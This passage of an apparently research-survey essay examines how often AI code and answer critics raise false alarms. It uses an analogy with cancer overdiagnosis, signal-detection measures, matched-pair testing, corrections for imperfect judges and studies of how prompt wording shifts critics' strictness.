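Researchers can't identify individual overdiagnosed patients, but they can estimate their number from a randomised trial. At first the screened group has more diagnosed cancers than the control group, partly because screening finds some early. After screening stops, the control group should catch up as its undiagnosed cancers cause symptoms. Any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis.

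In the Malmö trial of breast screening in Sweden, doctors had found 741 cancers in the screened group and 591 in the control group after ten years. Over the next 15 years the gap narrowed from 150 to 115. Welch and Black show that the 115 extra cancers are 16% of all cancers in the screened group, but 24% of the roughly 477 that screening itself found. The second figure is more useful to a woman whose mammogram has just revealed a cancer.

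The length of follow-up can matter even more. Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up*, studied a British trial that invited nearly 200,000 men for a single blood test for prostate cancer. They calculated the excess as

$$\text{excess at } t \text{ years} = \frac{\text{share diagnosed if invited} - \text{share diagnosed in control group}}{\text{share with a cancer found by the screening test}}$$

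At 15 years, this was (7.08% − 6.94%) / 1.19%, or about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 27%. The same calculation gave about 80% at five years and 40% at ten, so stopping at five years would have made many early diagnoses look unnecessary. Welch and Black's estimate for prostate screening, about 60%, came from a different trial without long-term follow-up, and they warned that it might be too high.

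Published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening run from under 5% to around 50%. Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, argue that many of the high estimates result from short follow-up. They simulated a screening programme with no overdiagnosis, in which every cancer would eventually have caused symptoms. After 20 years, women of screening age still had 37% more diagnoses than they would have had without screening. The excess almost vanished only after 25 to 30 years, and only if the count included women up to ten years above the screening age.

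Some researchers correct for early diagnosis statistically instead of waiting. In *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography*, a study of Italian programmes, this reduced the excess from 36.2% to 4.6%. The correction depends on an assumption about how much earlier screening finds a cancer. Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) argue in *Estimation of lead time and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* that researchers often overestimate this lead time. Including harmless tumours, which would never have caused symptoms, makes the average lead time look too long, and the correction then counts overdiagnosed cancers as early ones. Duffy, Lynge and Jonsson (2009) answered in *Reply* that their lead time estimate of 2.4 years agreed with models that allow for tumours that never progress.

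Recent evidence gives Gøtzsche and colleagues some support. Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026), in *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, fitted two models to data from Slovenia's breast screening programme. Assuming that every tumour would progress, they estimated that screening brought diagnosis forward by 3.8 years on average. When they allowed some tumours never to progress, the model fitted better and the estimate fell to 1.8 years. Using the better model, they estimated that 33% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed, close to the 36% they got by counting excess cancers. Their result depends on an assumed mathematical form for the lead time, but it shows that correcting for early diagnosis doesn't always make the estimate of overdiagnosis small.

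Defenders of screening also point to the deaths it prevents. In Malmö there were 62 fewer breast cancer deaths in the screened group, or about one for every two overdiagnosed women. *Balancing harms and benefits of service mammography screening programs* gives a more favourable ratio, between 0.6 and 1 overdiagnosed tumour for each life saved. The balance can also improve with time. *New biomarkers and multiplex tests for diagnosis of aggressive prostate cancer* reports that in the large European prostate trial, doctors had to treat 48 men to prevent one death after 9 years of follow-up, but only 18 after 16 years. A programme can overdiagnose many people and still be worthwhile. Thyroid screening is harder to defend because no randomised trial has confirmed that it works, according to *Beyond Overdiagnosis*.

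### Minor flaws as a reservoir

Welch and Black write about cancer, so applying their account to AI critics is an analogy. But part of the argument comes from work on AI critics, where Trębacz and colleagues give the example of the typo in a personal notebook.

Minor defects in code are like the reservoir of undetected disease in a population. Almost any program of a few hundred lines has an unclear name, a redundant check or an outdated comment, much as almost any thyroid may contain a tiny tumour. A more thorough critic is like a more sensitive test, and revision is like treatment. Needlessly revising a program to fix a real but trivial flaw corresponds to an overdiagnosis, while an invented flaw corresponds to a false positive.

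Better detection reduces false positives but can increase overdiagnosis. If a test of critics counts a program as flawed for any real defect, nearly every program is flawed, and a critic that objects to all of them has a precision close to 100%. Higher sensitivity (d') on such a test means only that the critic is better at telling real defects from imaginary ones. For sensitivity to measure what users need, the people labeling the test must count a program as flawed only if it has a defect worth fixing.

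Correct objections can therefore make a critic less useful. Suppose two critics, both of which report only real flaws, review a program with 3 serious bugs and 60 minor defects. Fixing a serious bug saves 300 minutes of later trouble, while fixing a minor defect saves 2. Each objection takes 1 minute to read. Each fix takes 9 minutes and has a 1% chance of introducing a new serious bug, which adds an average of 3 minutes of later trouble.

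| | Brief critic | Searching critic |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bugs reported | 2 | 3 |
| Minor defects reported | 3 | 50 |
| Invented flaws | 0 | 0 |
| Minutes saved by fixing everything reported | 606 | 1,000 |
| Minutes spent reading and fixing | 50 | 530 |
| Expected cost of new bugs, in minutes | 15 | 159 |
| **Net minutes saved** | **541** | **311** |
| **Net minutes saved if the author fixes only the serious bugs** | **571** | **811** |

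The searching critic finds one more serious bug and is still worth 230 minutes less if the author fixes everything. A count of invented flaws would show no difference between the two critics, and a count of serious bugs found would favour the worse one. The last row reverses the result. If the author can recognise the serious bugs and ignore the rest, the searching critic is clearly better. So the harm comes from finding minor defects and then treating them all as though they mattered. (A later section gives a general formula for the value of a review comment.)

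Whether a defect matters also depends on how long the work will be in use. Brentnall and colleagues estimate that when screening finds prostate cancer in a 50-year-old man, there is a 16% chance that it would otherwise have gone undiagnosed for the next 15 years. For an 80-year-old the chance is 58%, mostly because he is more likely to die of something else first. Similarly, a function that will fail in 2038 is a problem in a bank's payment system but not in a script that its author will delete within a week. The code may be identical in both cases, so a critic that sees only the code can't tell whether the defect matters.

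The biases in survival figures have counterparts in AI criticism too. Suppose a company reports that 95% of the programs its critic flagged ran without trouble after revision. That figure will rise if the critic starts flagging more trivial defects, since programs with only trivial defects would have run without trouble anyway. A critic that finds a serious bug an hour before the automated tests would have found it saves an hour but doesn't prevent a failure. And a critic that searches old code will mostly find harmless defects, because users have already run into many of the harmful ones. The closest equivalent to a death rate is the number of serious failures in use. If objections increase tenfold and failures don't fall, most of the extra objections were probably not worth acting on.

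### Where the analogy breaks down

Surgeons can't put a thyroid back, but a programmer can restore the previous version of a file in seconds and rerun the tests. Needless revision is therefore usually much less harmful than needless surgery, and it makes sense to tolerate more of it. This is less true of an essay or a proof, where no automatic test will show that a revision made things worse and someone has to notice before they can undo it. (Experiments on revision, covered later, measure how often this happens.)

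A software defect is also often easier to judge than a tumour. A programmer can work out what happens if a variable keeps its unhelpful name, or run the program on the input that supposedly breaks it. Doctors rarely get to see what happens if they leave a tumour alone, though Welch and Black describe one exception. Japanese doctors offered to monitor small neuroblastomas, a childhood cancer, instead of treating them immediately. The parents of 11 of the 17 babies accepted, and all 11 tumours shrank.

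Other differences make minor flaws in programs more important than the analogy suggests. Fifty unclear names in one program can together make it hard to change safely, whereas harmless tumours in different people don't add up to a dangerous one. In the example above, if fixing a minor defect saves 7 minutes instead of 2, the searching critic is slightly better even when the author fixes everything. A small defect can also be evidence of a larger one. If a comment gives a distance in miles but the code uses kilometres, the comment might contain a typo, or another part of the program might be passing in the wrong unit.

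Screening for cervical and bowel cancer finds growths that are not yet cancer, and doctors can remove them before they become dangerous. Welch and Black see little sign of cancer overdiagnosis in either case, because diagnoses of both cancers are falling. But some of the growths would never have become cancer, so the growths themselves may still be overdiagnosed. Whether it's worth acting on small abnormalities depends on how often they lead to serious harm and how much the treatment costs, and both vary a great deal between kinds of abnormality.

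Oh and colleagues suggest that years of screening may have used up part of South Korea's reservoir of undiagnosed thyroid tumours. The share of needle biopsies that led to a cancer diagnosis fell from 36.5% in 2004 to 25.1% in 2011, which fits that explanation, though doctors may also have been testing less suspicious lumps. Revising a program, however, can add minor defects as well as remove them, because it introduces new code. A generator that keeps revising until a thorough critic has nothing left to report may therefore never finish.

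Doctors have responded to overdiagnosis partly by changing how they handle small findings. In 2010, new Korean guidelines advised against needle biopsies for thyroid lumps under 5 mm unless there were other signs of cancer, and Oh and colleagues think this may have helped start the decline in diagnoses. Welch and Black also recommend testing rules that require an abnormality to grow before doctors act on it, as is already standard for small lesions in CT screening for lung cancer. A critic reviewing code could similarly record an unclear name without asking for a revision, and raise it only if the same problem spreads through the program.

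## How to measure a critic's false alarms

To find out how often a critic objects to sound work, researchers have to show it work they already know is sound. The most informative tests include two versions of each item, one sound and one with a single flaw. If the flawed programs in a test were longer than the sound ones, a critic that objected to long programs would seem good at finding bugs. When the two versions differ only in the flaw, no other difference between them can explain why the critic objects to one and approves the other.

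A tester can get code with and without a known bug by taking the versions from before and after a bug fix, or by planting a bug in working code. For short answers, software can generate both correct and incorrect versions. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four programs that compare a model's mathematical answer with an answer key. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection was a false alarm. Other rewrites changed the value, so any acceptance was a miss. The test produced 307,420 verdicts without hand-labeled answers.

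The four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the harmless rewrites. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. Another program tolerated errors of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the right answer was 10,000 or more. Its average error rate on these answers was 16%, which isn't accurate for either group, so it helps to report results separately for each kind of item.

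The same method works on an AI critic. If the critic approves a correct program but rejects it after someone swaps two lines whose order doesn't matter, the rejection is a false alarm.

Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections. One program gave no verdict on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites but was right about all the others. If a crash counted as a rejection, a program that crashed on every wrong answer would get a perfect score for catching them. AI critics can also fail to give a verdict, by refusing to answer or by replying in a format the scoring software can't read.

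### From verdicts to d' and c

A basic test has five steps:

1. Prepare at least 100 items, each in a sound and a flawed version, and never show the critic both versions together.
2. Run the critic several times on each version, with the same instructions and settings as in real use.
3. Record each result as an objection, an approval or no verdict.
4. Calculate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and from them d' and c.
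5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole items.

The fourth step fails if the critic catches every flaw, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction. For both flawed and sound items, it adds 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of verdicts before dividing. If a critic objects to all 100 flawed items and 12 of the 100 sound ones, the corrected rates are 100.5/101 and 12.5/101, or 99.5% and 12.4%. The formulas from the section on signal detection theory then give a d' of 3.7 and a c of −0.7.

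The correction makes it possible to calculate d', but when a critic is near perfect, the result partly reflects the size of the test. A critic that catches every flaw has a corrected z(H) of 2.0 if the test has 20 flawed items, 2.6 if it has 100 and 3.3 if it has 1,000.

Repeated runs are useful because a language model may give different verdicts on the same item. Suppose two critics each object to 10% of sound work. One objects to the same tenth of the sound items every time, while the other has a 10% chance of objecting to each sound item on each run. Taking the majority verdict of five runs would cut the second critic's false-alarm rate to about 1% and leave the first critic's unchanged.

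However, five runs on one item tell a researcher less than single runs on five items. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which programs checked eight answers to each question, and their errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.53. By the standard formula, each group of eight verdicts then inflates the variance by 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7 times. In that case 800 verdicts on 100 questions are worth about 170 independent ones. (Some of the correlation may simply reflect how hard each question was.)

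This is why the last step resamples whole items. A program draws 100 items at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps both versions and all runs of each. It calculates d' and c, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single verdicts would make the range too narrow.

### FlipAct's graded scale

Values of c from different tests aren't directly comparable, as explained earlier. Dong and colleagues try to avoid this problem with FlipAct, a test that gives every question a graded evidence score. FlipAct is about when a model should act, but its method could also be used to test critics.

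Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and the model answers whether using the tool would be wise. The situation has a position *v* on a scale where 0 is the goal, and the tool moves it by *m* steps. The evidence score is how much closer to the goal the tool brings it:

$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + m|$$

A tool's score is the number of steps it moves a room's humidity toward normal. In a very dry room, two steps below normal, a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2, and an industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3. In a dangerously wet room, three steps above normal, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier scores +3. Each tool is right in one room and wrong in the other, so a model that favors humidifiers regardless of the room gains nothing.

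Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\Delta U - \tau)}}$$

The slope, *a*, corresponds to sensitivity. The crossing point, τ, corresponds to the criterion and is the score at which the model answers yes half the time. A model with a positive τ requires more evidence than it should before answering yes. Of the 21 models whose crossing point could be determined, 18 had a positive one. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10, so size alone doesn't determine the criterion.

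The models' answers depended on whether a tool helped or harmed and hardly at all on how much, and a simple step function predicted new answers as well as the curve did. Nine of the 21 models said yes less than half the time at every score, so their crossing points are extrapolations. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign and rank order of τ. A model's crossing point also had almost no correlation (−0.01) with its c on a benchmark about calling software tools, so researchers can use a common scale to compare models on one task but not to predict how readily they will act on another.

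Some apparent caution is a bias toward the word "no". The researchers also asked each question in reverse ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" meant "act". In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, this bias accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. Anyone testing a critic can easily check for it by asking both "Is this code correct?" and "Does this code contain a bug?"

A graded test of a critic needs a flaw that varies in degree. Suppose a specification requires a function to respond within 200 milliseconds, and the test includes versions that take from 120 to 280. A critic that starts objecting more than half the time at 170 milliseconds rejects work that meets the requirement, while one that starts at 230 lets violations through. Many flaws, such as using the wrong variable, don't vary in degree and can't be tested this way.

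### Scoring critiques with several comments

A code review may contain ten comments, of which one identifies a real bug, three are invented and six are trivial. Scoring the whole review as a single objection would lose most of this information. Radiologists have the same problem when a scan may show several tumours, and they use a method called free-response ROC analysis. The radiologist marks every suspicious spot and rates their confidence in each. A mark close enough to a real tumour counts as a find, and any other mark counts as false. The curve plots the share of tumours found against the average number of false marks per image.

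To adapt this to critics, a tester sorts each comment into real, invented or trivial. The critic gets a hit only if a comment identifies the actual flaw, so a right verdict for a wrong reason earns nothing. The tester also counts the false comments on each sound item. A critic reviewing 50 matched pairs, with a confidence rating on each comment, might produce these results:

| Comments included | Flaws found, for the right reason | False comments per sound item | Sound items with at least one false comment |
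|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 90% or more | 40% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Confidence 60% or more | 64% | 0.5 | 39% |
| All | 80% | 2.0 | 86% |

The last column assumes that false comments fall on items at random, so if items average λ false comments each, a share of $1 - e^{-\lambda}$ have at least one. This column can't exceed 100%, so it barely distinguishes a critic that makes four false comments per program from one that makes ten, although a developer would notice the difference. Counting invented and trivial comments separately also helps.

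Kim, Yoon and colleagues scored scientific reviews in much this way in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They rated each correct criticism as significant, marginally significant (a typo, say) or not worth including. For criticisms that were at least marginally significant, they then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

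The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. On all three measures together, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 60.0% of the time and the best-rated human 48.2%. The instructions limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A critic limited to its five strongest points will probably look more precise than the same critic without a limit, so these figures may not hold for reviewers that list everything they notice.

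The study also shows why one person's list of flaws is a poor standard for scoring other reviewers. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first one's points, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. Both would seem to have missed about three quarters of the flaws if they were scored against the first reviewer's list. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing that any human had raised. An automatic comparison would have marked all of these as invented, including the correct ones.

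### Why F1 and agreement can mislead

Researchers often summarise a critic with its F1 score, which combines the hit rate with precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

F1 scores on a balanced test can hide large differences in false alarms. When half the items are flawed, a critic with d' = 2 has an F1 of 0.79 at both c = −1 and c = 0.5, though it rejects 50% of sound work at c = −1 and 7% at c = 0.5. If only 5% of the work is flawed, as might happen in use, the scores fall to 0.17 and 0.47 respectively. The balanced test also makes mediocre scores look respectable, because a critic that objects to everything gets 0.67.

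Agreement with human labels is a form of accuracy, so it too can hide a critic's criterion. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, has the same problem. On a balanced test with d' = 2, kappa is 0.48 at both c = 1 and c = −1, though the first critic rejects 2% of sound work and the second rejects half of it. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for spotting flawed work and recognising sound work, is also the same for both. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate next to any of these scores takes one extra line and removes the ambiguity.

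### Estimating the true flaw rate

A company may want to know what share of its generator's output is flawed. The share that a critic objects to is usually the wrong answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If *q* is the share that the critic objects to and *p* is the true share of flawed work, then

$$q = Hp + F(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - F}{H - F}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI judges, but in terms of correct answers rather than flaws.

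Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so H is 0.7 and F is 0.1. This judge objects to 13% of the work if 5% is flawed, and to 46% if 60% is flawed. Its objection rate matches the true flaw rate only when 25% of the work is flawed, because false alarms and misses then cancel out. Applying the correction to the 13% gives (0.13 − 0.10) / 0.6, or 5%, which is the true flaw rate.

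This example assumes that H and F are known exactly. In practice people estimate them from a calibration set that humans have labeled, and this adds uncertainty. With *n* items for the critic to check and a calibration set of $m_f$ flawed and $m_s$ sound items, the variance that Lee and colleagues give becomes, in the notation used here,

$$\text{Var}(p) \approx \frac{1}{(H-F)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + p^2\,\frac{H(1-H)}{m_f} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_s}\right]$$

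Suppose the judge checks 10,000 items and the calibration set has 100 flawed and 100 sound ones. The estimate is 5% plus or minus 9 percentage points, which is nearly useless. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Raising the number of sound calibration items to 1,000 shrinks the margin to about 3 points, but adding flawed ones would barely change it. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

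The correction can also give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether items that other models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's accuracy on missing items was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, H − F (Youden's index), is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator.

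A critic's overall rate can be nearly right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. The judge of recommendations got 24 items wrong, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these errors partly cancelled out, its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. That may be accurate enough for comparing two generators, but it isn't accurate enough for deciding which items to fix.

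The most serious problem is that H and F may change between calibration and use. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the two sets of work differ, but this can hold only if H and F are the same in both, and they often won't be. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. Suppose its false-alarm rate is 10% for both generators and 20% of the strong generator's work is flawed. The verifier will object to 11.4% of that work, and a correction that still uses the 68% rate will give a flaw rate of 2.4% instead of 20%. The company would wrongly conclude that its new generator was excellent.

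### Labels, planted flaws and base rates

Items labeled "sound" often contain real flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of Python problems whose original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, about half of those programs were wrong. Suppose 8% of the supposedly sound items in a test are flawed, and a critic objects to 90% of flawed items and 5% of truly sound ones. Its measured false-alarm rate will be about 12%, and most of its apparent false alarms will be correct objections. This mislabeling inflates the measured rate more for critics that are better at finding flaws.

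A faulty test can also make a correct approval look like a missed flaw. Elasky and colleagues audited 1,140 tasks in a coding benchmark and changed the description or the tests of 768. One task description specified a series covering a range of days, including both the first and the last. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test accepted only nine. A critic that approved a ten-day solution was right according to the description but was recorded as having missed a flaw. Mismatches of this kind were the largest source of approvals scored as wrong in the researchers' debates on that benchmark.

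It is therefore worth having people re-examine a sample of the items on which the critic and the labels disagree, and some on which they agree. The reviewers should judge each item before they see the critic's verdict. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed human labelers the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it.

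Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) created wrong answers to school mathematics problems by changing numbers in correct ones. A solution with one altered number may contradict itself in the next line, whereas a generator that misinterprets a problem often writes a consistent solution to the wrong problem. A high hit rate on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that a critic will find natural ones. The false-alarm rate doesn't have this weakness, because it is measured on the unaltered answers.

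A critic's measured false alarm rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard problems in the test. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter. Testing it only on easy problems would show very little about how often it rejects right answers to hard ones.

Finally, half of the items in a matched test are flawed, but the share may be far smaller in use. A tester can recalculate precision for any base rate, but this requires an accurate false-alarm rate. If a critic raises no false alarms on 100 sound items, its true rate could be as high as 3%. With a hit rate of 90% and flaws in 5% of the work, its precision could then be anywhere from 61% to 100%. A test for a critic that will mostly review sound work should therefore contain many more sound items than flawed ones. The recalculation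 also assumes that the critic behaves the same way when flaws are rare, an assumption the next section examines.

### Which way critics err

The table below compares nine critics and verifiers using the same measures. The first five come from Elasky and colleagues' debate study, which included programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues give each error as a share of all answers, so the table converts it to a share of the wrong or right answers. The sixth is a language model whose error rates Gupta and Joshi take from a paper by Cai and colleagues. The last three are reward models, which score answers during training, with rates from El Mansouri and colleagues. The values of d' and c are calculated from the two rates, with the log-linear correction for the debate critics.

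| Critic or verifier | Task | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic puzzles | 22% | 1% | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 51% | 3% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 53% | 4% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 27% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 37% | 16% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Language model verifier | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
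| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

All five debate critics objected too rarely. They endorsed more wrong answers than they rejected right ones, even though right answers were about twice as common and so offered more chances for a false alarm. This is good evidence against the idea that AI critics always find something wrong. The evidence is limited because the same model wrote and criticised the answers in each pairing, and a model may well be unusually bad at spotting its own mistakes. Elasky and colleagues had another model review the transcripts, and it classified 85 to 100% of wrongful endorsements as cases where the critic had accepted the answer's framing of the problem without checking it against the task.

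In the same study, critics invented flaws, mostly in code. In one case Qwen3.5-122B traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The model defending the program pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. Such errors were rare in the logic puzzles, perhaps because a false claim about a pattern is easy to check against the worked examples, while a false trace of a program looks convincing to anyone who doesn't run it.

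AceMath-7B-RM errs heavily in the other direction. Its 2.0% miss rate comes from planted errors, so it may miss natural errors more often, but its 39.2% false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the planted errors. Its d' is one of the higher values in the table, so its main problem here is the threshold. Reward models produce a continuous score, and El Mansouri and colleagues used a threshold to convert it to accept or reject. The figures therefore describe the model and the threshold together, and someone using the same model with a different threshold could report the opposite bias.

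Other studies also disagree on whether critics err more by rejecting or by accepting. Mahmud's chip reviewers rejected correct designs far more often than they missed bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that language models checking answers against a list of criteria mostly err by accepting. A weaker judge wrongly credited 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly denied 4.4%. Repair tests written by language models, however, were too strict. Of these tests, 61.9% were defective, and they rejected even the reference solution.

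A single model's more common error can also change with the setup. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged answers to the logic puzzles in Elasky and colleagues' study without any discussion, it rejected right answers on 21.0% of the puzzles and endorsed wrong ones on 16.0%. After it read the other model's defence of each answer, it rejected right answers on 2.5% and endorsed wrong ones on 27.7%.

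## How instructions, context and the rarity of flaws shift the threshold

Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts on the logic puzzles show that one model can have different operating points depending on what it reads. The operating point also depends on the model's instructions, so a team that measures the false alarm rate under one prompt can't assume the same rate under another.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

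In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen gave five models more than 1,400 short Python programs from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Half the programs were correct and half were buggy, and each came with a written requirement. Every model judged every program under three prompts. Under the first, the model only answered YES or NO to whether the code met the requirement. Under the second, it also explained its answer, and under the third, it explained any objection and then fixed the code.

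The table shows the results for HumanEval, which has more reliable labels than MBPP and more programs than QuixBugs. The first figure in each pair is the share of buggy programs the model missed, and the second is the share of correct programs it rejected. The d' and c values, calculated from these rates with the log-linear correction, compare the first prompt with the third.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | d' | c |
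|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% / 26% | 0% / 59% | 0% / 73% | 2.6 → 2.1 | −0.6 → −1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% / 26% | 1% / 34% | 1% / 36% | 2.6 → 2.7 | −0.6 → −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% / 26% | 7% / 23% | 5% / 34% | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.4 → −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7% / 36% | 15% / 31% | 5% / 49% | 1.8 → 1.7 | −0.6 → −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% / 57% | 7% / 87% | 6% / 84% | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.6 → −1.3 |

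All five models became more willing to object when they also had to supply a fix, but their sensitivity changed much less. GPT-4o shows the largest fall in d', though some of that may be an artefact of the statistical correction, because it missed none of the 164 bugs under the third prompt. GPT-4o caught 4 more bugs but rejected 77 more correct programs.

Longer prompts didn't always make the models stricter. Gemini and Mistral rejected fewer correct programs when they only had to explain their judgments, and Mistral also missed more bugs. On QuixBugs, which has only 40 pairs, Llama made more errors of both kinds under the third prompt, rejecting 78% of correct programs instead of 53% and missing 30% of bugs instead of 28%.

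Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 rejections of programs labeled correct. In 48%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14% the model added a requirement, in 13% it alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as stopping a loop one step early), and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so if the labels were right, the models were mostly inventing flaws, not nitpicking.

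Asking for a fix changes the verdict even though the model gives its verdict before writing any explanation. By then, the model has already processed the whole prompt, which required an explanation and a fix only after a NO. A model that tends to complete every step of a task might lean towards NO because that answer leads to more steps. GPT-4o's contradictions fit this idea. In 93% of the 61 cases where its verdict and explanation disagreed, it rejected the program and then wrote an explanation that supported accepting it. But Gemini mostly contradicted itself in the other direction, so this can't fully explain the effect.

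Jin and Chen had already suspected the fix step in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), where they tried two prompts without it. One had the model list what the program had to do and check the code against each item, and the other had it describe what the code actually did and compare that with the requirement. These prompts did better than asking for a plain verdict in 14 of 18 comparisons, and GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval programs rose from 52% to as much as 85%. But the experiment used only correct programs, so a prompt that made models approve everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the new prompts improved the models' judgment or just made them more lenient.

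### Newer models and corrected labels

The models in the table are old; GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models. It used the same programs and prompts and added Java versions of the HumanEval problems.

Farrag first checked the labels and found serious problems. The software meant to test the MBPP programs defined its tests but never ran them. The 533 MBPP pairs also contained only 91 different correct programs, so one mislabeled program could count against a critic several times. Farrag removed programs whose labels failed a check or that the available tests couldn't assess, which left 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones.

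On these programs, the false-alarm rate averaged 10.6% when the prompt asked for a verdict alone, 14.0% when it also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when it asked for an explanation and a fix. The miss rate barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. These averages correspond to a fall in c from about −0.5 to −0.7 and in d' from 3.6 to 3.4. Every model rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the verdict-only prompt. The increase ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna, which already rejected 25% of correct programs, to 8.3 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

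Farrag then re-examined the "correct" programs that the critics had rejected and found that most of these apparent false alarms were justified, because the programs were wrong. In total, 79 programs that had passed the label check failed on some valid input. With the corrected labels, false alarms rose from 3.7% to 5.9%. Some programs failed only at a numeric limit, for example when a number was too large for the type of variable that stored it. If those programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a critic had rejected.

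Bad labels don't explain why the older models did so much worse. Scored with the original labels and method, Farrag's models went from 14.9% false alarms to 20.3% when asked for a fix, while the older models had gone from 41.9% to 60.7%. Asking for a fix still makes critics stricter by a similar proportion, 37% for the newer models and 45% for the older ones, but the newer models start from a much lower false alarm rate.

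More capable models may also be less affected. Claude Opus 5.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose 1.9 points under the longest prompt, compared with 7.8 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag found a similar gap between two Qwen models, but two pairs are too few to establish a rule.

The extra objections can be worthwhile. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the longest prompt adds about 2 false alarms and produces about 9 fixes that pass the tests. A developer who wants to know what to change may well accept that, but an automatic gate that uses only the verdict gets the false alarms without benefiting from the fixes.

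### Explaining before or after the verdict

An explanation can also reduce false alarms if the critic writes it before the verdict. In Mahmud's main test of models that review chip designs, the models gave their verdict first and a short reason afterwards. Mahmud then told the models to trace the design step by step before deciding. Three models that normally gave short answers became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs.

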